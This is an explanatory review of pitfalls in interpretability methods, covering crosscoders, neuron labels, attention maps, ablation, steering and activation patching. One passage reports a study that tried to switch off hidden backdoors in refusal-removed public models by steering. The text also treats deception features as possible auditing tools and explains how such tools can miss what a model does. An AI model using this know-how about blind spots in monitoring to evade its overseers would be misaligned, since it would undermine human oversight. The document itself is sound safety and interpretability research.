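Méloux and colleagues don't ask for any of these checks in exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. Someone who is browsing features can reasonably follow one up without first training an SAE on a random network, as long as they run that comparison before claiming that the model learned the feature.

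### Features that the training loss invented

A tool can also create a false finding from two fully trained networks. Developers often want to know what further training has added to a model, since unwanted behaviour such as sycophancy can appear at this stage. One method is the crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns a single dictionary of features for two models. Each feature has one activation but two decoder vectors, one for the base model and one for the version trained to chat. If only the base model's vector has shrunk to zero length, the feature seems to be new. Earlier work had found groups of these "chat-only" features, and researchers suspected that they represented concepts the chat model had learned in fine-tuning.

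Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that most of the chat-only features they examined were not specific to the chat model. The cause was the penalty that keeps the number of active features low. For a feature with activation f, it adds to the loss an amount proportional to

f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

where the two terms in brackets are the lengths of the feature's vectors.

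This penalty can erase a concept from the base model's side. Take a simplified case in which a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, the activation is fixed at 1, and the penalty has a weight of 0.8. For each model, training looks for the length b that minimises

(strength − b)² + 0.8b

The best length is the strength minus 0.4, or zero if that would be negative. The chat vector therefore gets a length of 0.6 and the base vector gets zero. The feature looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the concept at nearly a third of its strength in the chat model.

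The penalty also doesn't discourage duplicates. The dictionary can represent a concept that both models share as one feature with two vectors, or as two features with one vector each, for the same total penalty. In the second case, the dictionary contains a "chat-only" and a "base-only" feature for the same concept. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with vectors pointing in exactly the same direction.

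To detect both problems, they took each chat-only feature's chat vector and calculated how much of it best fits the base model's activations, then divided this by the corresponding amount for the chat model. A result near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a result near 1 means it is equally present in both. In the simplified case the result is 0.3. They applied versions of this check to 3,176 chat-only features from a crosscoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B, and most failed.

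They then trained a second crosscoder with no penalty on length. It keeps a fixed number of the most active features in each batch of text, so a duplicated concept uses up two places instead of one. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the check. One is strongly active on "When were you scared?" and much less on "When are people scared?", so it seems to respond to personal questions put to the model. Others respond to false statements by the user or to different reasons for refusing a request.

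An intervention supported the distinction. The researchers added groups of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap to the real chat model's predictions. They ranked the second crosscoder's features by how much longer each feature's chat vector was than its base vector. Over the first few words of a reply, adding the top half of the ranking closed 50% of the gap, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. In the first crosscoder, the same ranking did not predict which features closed more of the gap.

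The usual quality measures would not have revealed the fault, because the two crosscoders closed almost exactly the same share of the gap when all their features were included. Someone browsing the first crosscoder might have noticed that many chat-only features were hard to interpret, but could easily have attributed this to the model rather than the crosscoder.

Minder and colleagues point out that the second crosscoder still can't distinguish a concept the model learned during chat training from one it already had and now uses on different inputs. They studied only the middle layers of small models. Over full replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as the features did. An auditor could therefore read every chat-only feature, find nothing alarming, and still miss a change that the crosscoder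 never captured.

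## Checking that a label fits everything the unit responds to

A feature that responds to contract disputes but is labelled "deception" can pass all of these checks, because the feature is real and only its label is wrong. To find the mistake, the researcher has to look at weaker activations, other kinds of text, and texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature, all of which the dashboard leaves out.

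### A neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for meaningful neurons in BERT's final layer, where the model represents each sentence as 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and read the sentences that produced its highest values.

Neuron 221 had different top examples in different datasets, though the model was the same. Among questions from the website Quora, it was most active on those about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. Someone who saw only these might have labelled it "song titles". Among sentences from Wikipedia, its top examples included several that began with a date and reported an event, such as Everton football club's talks about a new stadium. Among sentences from novels, they included people taking things out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase.

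To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences from one of four datasets. Each set contained the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, the ten that most activated a random direction in the same 768-dimensional space, or ten picked at random. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Two people judged each set, and a pattern had to cover at least three of the ten sentences.

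| Sentences shown | Number | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns in the top-activating sets were also stronger, covering an average of about seven sentences, compared with five in the random sets. But they seldom held across datasets. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

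The 14% figure is low partly because it counts only the random sets in which both annotators saw a pattern. Individual annotators saw one in about a third of the sets, which is the more relevant rate for someone browsing alone, with no second annotator to disagree.

The most worrying result is that random directions looked as meaningful as the neurons did, even though there is no reason to expect BERT to use a random direction. A coherent set of top examples is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is a natural unit of the model. Random directions are also an easy control to run, since they need no retraining and no second network.

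Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes, one of which is that each dataset covers only a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's dataset from its vector, so the top examples from each dataset came from different regions of the space.

Another cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. If the sentence that activates a neuron most is about a song, other sentences about songs have nearby vectors, so they also activate the neuron strongly. The top ten sentences then share a topic even if the neuron doesn't respond to that topic anywhere else. The last cause is that people see patterns that aren't there. The six annotators' averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set.

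Researchers need to look at each dataset separately, because pooling them into one corpus would not have solved the problem. For most pairs of datasets, the ranges of a neuron's top ten activations did not overlap, so the top ten of the combined text would have come entirely from one dataset.

The study did find some patterns in BERT's neurons that held across all four datasets. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the activation rose. That is far more pairs than chance would produce. These trends run through the whole range of activations, so a list of the ten top-activating sentences can easily miss them. The experiment used one older model and a single vector per sentence, so its percentages may not carry over to SAE features, which activate on individual tokens.

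Labels for neurons in image models also depend on the dataset used to produce them. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used a standard method to label 123 neurons of a scene classifier twice, each time with a different collection of annotated photographs. The two labels were very different for 60 of the neurons. One neuron was labeled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. The researchers recommend using images similar to those the model was trained on.

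Synthetic pictures like those in OpenAI's Microscope, which a program generates to activate a neuron as strongly as possible, can mislead too, even though they seem to avoid the choice of dataset. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) gave an image classifier a few extra units that could tell synthetic pictures from photographs. They could then make the synthetic picture for any final-layer neuron show whatever they liked, including the Mona Lisa, while the classifier's accuracy on photographs fell by less than half a percentage point. This manipulation requires access to the model, but they also tested an unmodified one. Throughout the first two thirds of its layers, the activations for the synthetic picture of a class such as "cat" differed from those for photographs of cats about as much as the activations for photographs of unrelated things did. They recommend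 synthetic pictures for exploratory work but not for confirming anything.

### Two rates for every label

A label makes two claims about a unit: that the unit responds only to inputs that fit the label, and that it responds to all of them. Each claim has a rate that researchers can measure:

- **Fit rate:** of the inputs that activate the unit, the share that fit the label.
- **Response rate:** of the inputs that fit the label, the share that activate the unit.

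Suppose all 20 examples on a feature's page involve deception. A researcher draws 100 of the feature's activations at random from its whole range and finds that only 35 involve deception, a fit rate of 0.35. The researcher then collects 500 passages that involve deception, chosen without looking at the feature's activations, and finds that the feature is active on 150 of them, a response rate of 0.30. Used as a lie detector, this feature would miss 70% of the deceptive passages, and about two thirds of its positives would be false.

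F1, a standard summary, is the harmonic mean of the two rates:

F1 = 2 × 0.35 × 0.30 / (0.35 + 0.30) ≈ 0.32

The harmonic mean is low if either rate is low, so a label that is too broad or too narrow can't get a good F1. The label "text" would have a perfect fit rate for any feature of a language model, but a tiny response rate. A label that described a single example in detail would have a high response rate but a tiny fit rate.

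Papers usually call these rates precision and recall, but their definitions differ on which is which. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treats the label as a prediction of when the neuron will activate, so precision means the response rate. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) treats the feature as a detector for a concept, so precision means the fit rate. For the deception feature above, one paper would report a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.35, and the other would report the reverse, with the same F1.

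### What was wrong with the best labels for GPT-2

GPT-4 wrote labels for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, but only 5,203 of the labels captured more than half of the variance in their neuron's activation, according to the post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring label might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only describes a correlation.

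Huang and colleagues tested the best-scoring labels by taking a random sample of 300 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8 and measuring both rates for each. For the response rate, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put each one in a sentence. For the fit rate, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the label. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid.

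On average, the response rate was 0.64, the fit rate was 0.50, and F1 was 0.56. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Another, supposedly for colour words, responded to violet and pink but not magenta.

Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero. This makes the fit rate look worse than it would for strong activations alone, and GPT-4 had written its labels mainly to describe strong activations. It also makes the response rate look better, because even a weak activation counted as a response. Even so, more than a third of the fitting sentences produced no activation above zero.

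The original score missed these errors because of how OpenAI chose the test examples. Each label's score came from ten examples, five on which the neuron was most active and five picked at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The five top examples all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. The error will show only if "2001" turns up in one of the five random examples. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is

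1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

The label would therefore get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time, even though its response rate is only 0.5 if the test includes both years equally often.

Some labels are also too vague to test. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to". Another common form is a general category followed by "specifically" and a narrower one, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It isn't clear whether a question mark fits this label, and counting it as a fit or not could change both rates considerably.

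Huang and colleagues also checked whether the labels could pick out neurons that affect what GPT-2 writes. For tasks such as changing a verb's tense or naming a country's capital, they patched groups of neurons with activations from another prompt. Neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random, except on tasks with numbers, where they changed it somewhat more often. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words changed the answer far more often than either group.

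### Scoring methods that can't spot a bad label

Researchers have scored labels in many ways, some of which give full marks to labels that are obviously wrong. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compare 18 scoring methods in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They illustrate the problem with a neuron that responds to pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It is active on the dogs and the cat. Four possible labels would give these results:

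| Label | Fit rate | Response rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The fit rate alone can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the response rate alone can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". In one of the most common methods, researchers show people a unit's top-activating examples and ask whether the label describes them. This measures only the fit rate, and only for the strongest activations, so it favours labels that are too general.

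Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks on the scoring methods. Both start with a label known to be correct. The first removes half of the inputs marked as fitting, which makes the label too narrow. The second marks as many extra inputs at random, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 methods passed both checks, including F1 and ordinary correlation.

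Correlation failed when the researchers calculated it OpenAI's way, on a mixture of top-activating and random examples. Making the label too broad lowered the score for nearly every neuron when inputs were sampled uniformly, but only about 60% of the time with the mixture. Anthropic used the same kind of mixture in some of its early work on SAE features.

Methods often fail because most units are inactive most of the time. If a feature is active on 0.1% of tokens, a label that never predicts activation is 99.9% accurate. Accuracy was one of the methods that failed both checks.

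Passing the checks doesn't guarantee that a method is good, but methods that passed also tended to do well on a harder task. The researchers took neurons whose function they already knew, such as the final-layer neuron for "cat" in an image classifier, and measured how reliably each method scored the right label above wrong ones. Ordinary correlation did best on average, but it did worse than most other methods when used with the top-and-random mixture.

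### Texts that should activate a feature but don't

A dashboard doesn't show the response rate, because it includes only texts on which the feature was active. Even a perfect label can have a low response rate if the feature itself fails to activate on many texts that fit. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how reliably features activate on similar texts in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, without using labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated a feature and asked it to write ten more of the same kind. They call the share of new texts that activated the feature its sensitivity.

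They tested features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 with high scores (at least 0.9) on a standard interpretability test, 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts they seemed to be about, and 23 were active on a fifth or fewer.

The language model might simply have written bad imitations of a feature's real examples. To check, annotators compared texts with the real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it.

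Most of the tested features did well, but the researchers had excluded any that were active too rarely or that stopped responding when they shortened the surrounding text. This removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs, including any that depend on long passages, as a feature for deception might well do. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000.

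Chanin and colleagues found one cause of such gaps, which they call feature absorption. They studied the first letters of words, which are easy to check. In one Gemma Scope SAE, a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model can spell it.

The SAE had another feature for the word "short", and its vector included some of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers ablated this feature, the model became much less likely to give S as the first letter. The effect was no longer significant if they removed the "starts with S" part from the vector before ablating the feature. So the feature for "short" had absorbed the information that the word starts with S.

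The SAE's training encourages this. Every occurrence of "short" also starts with S, so the SAE has to represent both facts. Suppose they correspond to two perpendicular vectors of length 1. The SAE can use two features with an activation of 1 each, which adds 2λ to the loss. Or it can use one feature that points along the sum of the two vectors, with an activation of √2, which adds about 1.41λ. Both options reconstruct the model's activations perfectly, so training favours the single feature, and the general "starts with S" feature doesn't activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a tiny artificial example and found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

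The same thing could easily happen with a deception feature. If an SAE has a separate feature for insider trading, that feature might absorb the deception direction. The general feature would then fail to fire on an important kind of deception, and its dashboard wouldn't show the gap. Chanin and colleagues found the gaps for first letters by training a linear probe on labelled words and looking for words that the probe classified correctly but the feature missed. Someone studying deception could do the same, but good labelled examples are much harder to produce for deception than for spelling.

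### Reasoning features that respond to "wait"

Several teams have reported SAE features for reasoning. They usually find these features by comparing activations on text in which a model reasons step by step with activations on other text. The two kinds of text also use different words, so a feature that responds to "wait" or "let me check" will separate them very well without representing any reasoning.

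*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested the features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. It took the top 100 for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and added to ordinary text a few of the words or short phrases on which each feature was most active. This significantly raised the activation of between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

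That range includes small effects. The researchers also tried several ways of inserting the words and kept the strongest result for each feature, which makes an effect more likely to appear by chance. If only large effects count (an increase of at least 0.8 standard deviations), the range is 23% to 66% for the Gemma 3 and DeepSeek models. Even the lower range is a serious problem for anyone who took these features to represent reasoning.

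For 248 of the features that did not respond to inserted words, Gemini 3 Pro then searched for counterexamples. It proposed patterns that a feature might be detecting, such as openings like "Let's break down", and wrote passages that contained the pattern but no reasoning. It also paraphrased real reasoning. A passage without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted against it if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. After up to ten rounds, none of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

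Few features for any abstract idea are likely to pass a test in which a capable model has ten rounds to find counterexamples, and Gemini also helped judge the outcome. Running the same procedure on features known to track their concepts would show how often it rejects good ones. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing activations, so a model could still represent reasoning across many features.

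They suggest that the sparsity penalty is partly responsible. Suppose a word like "wait" adds a component of strength 1 along one direction, while the reasoning itself adds one of the same total strength spread over 100 directions, or about 0.1 along each. In their simplified model, a penalty of λ = 0.4 subtracts 0.2 from every component and sets anything smaller to zero. The "wait" component falls to 0.8, and nearly all of the reasoning component disappears. Real SAE training is more complicated, but the calculation shows how an SAE could lose the reasoning while still representing the word.

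### How to test a label

The researcher should first rewrite the label so that someone else could decide whether a text fits it. For example, they could replace "related to deception", which is too vague, with "the speaker states something they believe to be false, in order to mislead", although they would still have to decide whether jokes and fictional characters count. The researcher should write the label using one set of texts and score it on another.

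The next step is to run the feature on several kinds of text, such as web pages, novels, code and chat conversations, and look at the top examples from each separately. If the pattern changes from one dataset to the next, as it did for neuron 221, the label is wrong or at least incomplete. It helps to mix in sets of random texts and top examples for random directions, and to have a colleague judge them all blind.

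To measure the fit rate, the researcher needs activations from the whole range. Sampling equally from bands of different strength ensures that strong activations appear, but the researcher then has to weight each band by its size. Suppose the label fits 95% of the strongest 1% of activations, 60% of the next 9%, and 32% of the remaining 90%. The fit rate is

0.01 × 0.95 + 0.09 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.32 ≈ 0.35

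A simple average of the three bands would give 0.62. The figure for each band is worth publishing too. If 35 of 100 activations drawn at random from the whole range fit the label, the true rate is probably between 26% and 45%, which is precise enough to reject the label.

To measure the response rate, the researcher needs texts that fit the label and were chosen without looking at the feature's activations. A language model can write them, but it tends to produce typical cases, so it's better to include some real texts too. If the feature misses a whole category, such as financial fraud, the researcher should check whether a more specific feature is active there instead.

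Near misses are more informative counterexamples than random texts, because almost no random text comes close to fitting the label. For a deception feature, near misses could include an honest account of a spy's career, a sincere mistake, and a contract dispute in which nobody lied. The researcher should also try lies that contain none of the words that usually accompany deception. The reverse test is to insert the words that activate the feature most strongly into a recipe or a weather report. If the feature responds to the recipe but not to the lies, it is detecting vocabulary rather than deception.

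A label that fails may still be useful in a narrower form. If it fits nearly all activations above a certain strength, the researcher can limit the claim to those, provided they set the threshold before testing the narrower claim on new texts. They then have to use the same threshold to calculate the response rate, which will usually fall because weaker activations no longer count.

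## Checking that what is displayed affects the output

A label can correctly describe when a unit is active even if that activity doesn't affect the model's output. Researchers first debated this problem at length over attention maps. Experiments since 2019 have shown that a token can receive a large attention weight and make little difference to the output. For example, if a map shows a model attending to the word "waste" in a film review, that isn't enough to conclude that "waste" is why the model judged the review negative.

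### Heads with nothing to look for

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues recorded the attention patterns of all 144 BERT heads on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to separator tokens, which mark the end of each piece of text in the input. A typical passage had 128 tokens, two of them separators, so evenly spread attention would have given the separators about 1.6%.

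Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to a separator when its usual function doesn't apply, because its weights must sum to one and it can't attend to nothing. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs. It picks the right word 87% of the time, compared with 40% for a rule that always picks the word two places to the left. When the current word isn't a noun, the head mostly attends to a separator. Another possible explanation is that the separators hold a summary of the text for other heads to read. Heads would then have to collect that summary at the separator's own position, but there they put more than 90% of their attention on the separators themselves.

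The researchers then calculated how much BERT's loss would change if each attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to separators would have very little effect. This supports their explanation, although a gradient only estimates the effect of small changes.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show which words were responsible for a prediction. They mostly used recurrent networks with one attention layer on top. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads text word by word.

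Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. These were the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word and the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the words in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither of the other measures is a perfect guide to importance, but the two agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either.

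In simpler networks that processed each word separately, the correlation was about 0.65 on both datasets. The difference is likely because a recurrent network's vector for "waste" also contains information about the surrounding words, so attention to that position is not attention to the word alone. Transformers also mix information between positions, so the same caution applies to them after the first layer.

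In a second test, the researchers checked whether different attention weights would have changed the prediction. For one negative review, the model gave a 0.01 probability of a positive verdict and attended strongly to "waste". The researchers found another set of weights that favoured "was" and gave the same probability. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the probability by a median of only 0.006. They concluded that a map highlighting "waste" could not be the explanation if one highlighting "was" would have produced the same prediction.

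Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the rest of the network and altered them by hand, one text at a time. The trained model might never compute such weights, so getting the same answer from them is weak evidence about the weights it does compute. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to match the original predictions while attending to different words. This was possible on some datasets, but a simpler classifier performed worse with the alternative weights than with the original ones. The original weights therefore contained some information about the task that the alternatives lacked.

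The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports a failed attempt to train such alternatives for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Many words in a film review indicate the same verdict, whereas the answer to a question may appear in only one place in the text.

Jain and Wallace showed that an attention map alone doesn't establish why a model made a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that attention may still be informative, but their result doesn't support treating the map alone as an explanation either.

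### Multiplying the weight by the size of the vector

Part of the problem is that an attention map leaves out what the weights multiply. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring a token's contribution to a head's output by

α × ‖f(x)‖

Here α is the attention weight, f(x) is the token's value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix, and the double bars stand for the vector's length.

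Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on a separator whose transformed vector has length 0.5, and a weight of 0.2 on "report", whose vector has length 6. The contributions are

separator: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

"report": 0.2 × 6 = 1.2

An attention viewer would draw a thick line to the separator and a thin one to "report", although "report" contributes three times as much. Kobayashi and colleagues found that separators in BERT tend to have short vectors, which fits the idea that heads attend to separators when their function doesn't apply to the input.

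A vector's length alone doesn't show how much it affects the output. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out, and a long vector has no effect if no later part of the model responds to its direction. To find out whether "report" affects the verb, a researcher still has to change something and look at the result.

Researchers now often use attention displays, including newer viewers such as HeadVis, to choose which heads to experiment on. They can also usefully measure attention within an experiment. For example, to test whether one head influences where a later head attends, they can change the first head's output and check whether the later head's attention changes.

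### Ablation and the parts that take over

Suppose a researcher ablates a feature labelled "deception", and the share of prompts on which the model lies falls from 40% to 10%. This shows that the model's lying on these prompts depended on the feature, but not that the feature represents deception, because the model might need it to write any elaborate story.

The researcher should therefore also ablate, say, 50 other features that are about equally active on the same prompts. If none of them reduces lying as much, the chance of a randomly chosen feature doing so well is about 1 in 51, by the same formula as for random networks. The researcher should also measure the model's loss on ordinary text and read some of its replies, because a model that can no longer write coherently will also tell fewer lies. Setting an activation to zero can itself damage the model's output if the unit is never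 near zero in normal use, so researchers often replace the activation with its average.

Ablation can also fail to show an effect that exists. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues on backup behaviour, in which later parts of a model that are normally inactive take over when an earlier part stops working. On sentences like the earlier one about John, Mary and the milk, GPT-2 Small's name mover heads copy the right answer, "Mary", to the end of the sentence, and other heads act as their backups.

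Suppose the model's logit for "Mary" exceeds its logit for "John" by 3.5, and one name mover head contributes 2.0 of that. When the researcher ablates this head, a backup head that had contributed nothing adds 1.6. The margin between the logits falls only to 3.1, so the name mover head looks unimportant. The researcher can expose the backup by repeating the ablation while holding the later heads at their original outputs, in which case the margin falls to 1.5. The researcher can also ablate both heads.

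Backup behaviour matters for safety because developers may want to remove a capability by switching off the unit that seems responsible. If the capability persists, the unit may still have been responsible, because a backup may have taken over. Even if the capability disappears on the test prompts, a backup could still produce it on others.

### What steering can and cannot show

A successful steering experiment shows that adding a certain direction at a certain strength can cause a behaviour. It does not show whether the model uses that direction when nobody is steering it, or what the direction means. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added. For example, it may make replies negative in tone at one strength and do something unrelated at another.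 In a second experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards a third.

Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, so the experiments don't show that ordinary SAE features do the same. Hewitt anticipates this objection and argues that there is no good reason to consider SAE features more natural than these vectors. Either way, a researcher who has steered at only one strength shouldn't assume that half the strength would produce a milder version of the behaviour.

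The most important control is to steer with random directions of the same length. Any large enough push will change what a model writes, and some changes will look meaningful. If random directions only reword the replies while the chosen direction makes the model lie, the lying depends on the direction and not just on the size of the push. For an SAE feature, other features and individual neurons are also useful comparisons. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors steer about as well as trained methods, so an SAE feature that steers well may offer no practical advantage over a neuron.

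In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues showed in *Ghost Hunt* why the random control is needed. They were concerned about the thousands of public models that someone has modified to remove their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals upload most of these models, and any uploader could also have added a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that starts when a certain trigger appears in the prompt.

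The researchers tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They built a probe direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work on detecting backdoored models, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. If they had tested only the probe direction, they might have mistaken the effect of strong steering for evidence that they had found the backdoor.

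Anthropic's result was about detection, so this doesn't contradict it. A probe finds a direction along which the model's activations differ between two kinds of input, but the model may not use that direction to produce the behaviour. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model won't know the trigger.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. A model can still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a good paragraph, so any test for general damage should include open-ended replies. The measure of success should also allow for rewording. If a backdoored model always gives the same sentence after the trigger, a test that checks only for that exact sentence will count a slight rewording as evidence that the backdoor is gone.

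### A browser of interventions

Most feature browsers show the inputs that activate a unit. The *Neuron Persona Library* instead shows how pushing a neuron changes the model's output. It tests all 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, by pushing each one up and then down and asking the model "Who are you?" The model normally says that it is Qwen, a language model developed by Alibaba Cloud, but with one neuron in layer 7 pushed up, it answers "I am a smallpox virus."

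For each neuron, the creators added its output vector w to the residual stream h:

h′ = h ± α × r × w / ‖w‖

Here r is the typical length of the residual stream vector at that layer, and α sets the strength. They started with α at 1.25, lowered it in steps to as little as 0.5 if the reply was incoherent, and kept the coherent reply with the highest α. In 34,220 of the 884,736 final replies (about 4%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI.

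The library gives some of the context that the smallpox reply would lack if someone posted it alone. Visitors can see the normal answer, the strength of the push, and how rare these personas are, and they can look up any neuron by number.

The creators list several limitations. They used only one prompt, and a neuron may have a different effect on others. Claude Haiku 5.5 sorted and described the replies, and no human checked its labels. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies change when the model processes the same prompts in different batches. Of 580 clear personas that the creators reran in three batch layouts, 536 came out the same, so the clear cases are fairly stable. However, a visitor who picks an odd reply at random may be seeing an effect of batching rather than of the neuron.

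The page does not describe a control with random directions. If random vectors of the same length also produced a persona about 4% of the time, the personas would reveal little about neurons. At a strength of 1.25, the added vector is also longer than the typical vector it is added to, and a single neuron almost certainly contributes far less in normal use. The library is a good place to find neurons to study, but the smallpox reply doesn't show that the neuron represents smallpox or that the model contains a smallpox persona.

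### Patching, and a pathway that is normally off

Patching a whole head or layer can show that it carries information that differs between two prompts and affects the answer. The prompts should differ only in the property of interest, or the patch will carry other differences too. As controls, the researcher can patch between two prompts that share the property, which should change nothing, and patch other heads chosen at random. Backup behaviour can hide an effect, as it does with ablation.

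Researchers often want to patch something smaller than a head or a layer, such as a single direction v. They measure how far the activations on each prompt extend along v, then change only that amount:

patched h_B = h_B + (p_A − p_B) × v

Here p_A and p_B are the amounts along v on prompts A and B, and v has length 1. One way to find v is distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for the direction that, when patched, best changes the answer as intended.

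Makelov and colleagues showed that this procedure can succeed with a direction that the model doesn't normally use. For example, a part of the model might have just two activations. The first is +1 if Mary comes first in the sentence and −1 if John does, but it has no effect on later parts of the model. The second can affect later parts, but it is 0 on every sentence. This part therefore contributes nothing to the answer, and the model sends the order of the names by some other route.

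The activations are (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. Patching the first activation alone gives (1, 0), and nothing happens because nothing reads it. Patching the second alone replaces 0 with 0. Now let v be the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2. Then p_A − p_B is √2, and the patched activations are

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

After the patch, the second activation is 1, a value it never has on real text, and later parts of the model respond to it. The patch has switched on a normally inactive pathway, using a difference that otherwise has no effect. If the answer changes from one name to the other, the researcher may conclude that this part of the model stores the order of the names.

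Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in GPT-2 Small. They used DAS to find one direction in an MLP layer and another in the residual stream, and tested both on sentences with new names and wording. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the model has no preference on average, and above that it tends to prefer the wrong name.

| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
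|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that the layer's output matrix turns into zero. It can't affect anything by itself, yet most of the patch's effect disappeared without it. Patching the whole layer didn't help either, and made the model slightly more confident of the correct name. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. (The disconnected part there is the part that the name mover heads' queries ignore.)

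The same problem can affect claims about where a model stores facts. In GPT2-XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions in MLP layers that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but these also stopped working without their disconnected parts. They argue that a popular method of editing facts can work in the same way, by activating a dormant pathway. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

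### The reply, and what is still in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a network's activations naturally vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation spread over many neurons will often have a disconnected part. If so, losing the effect when that part is removed would not be evidence that the explanation is false.

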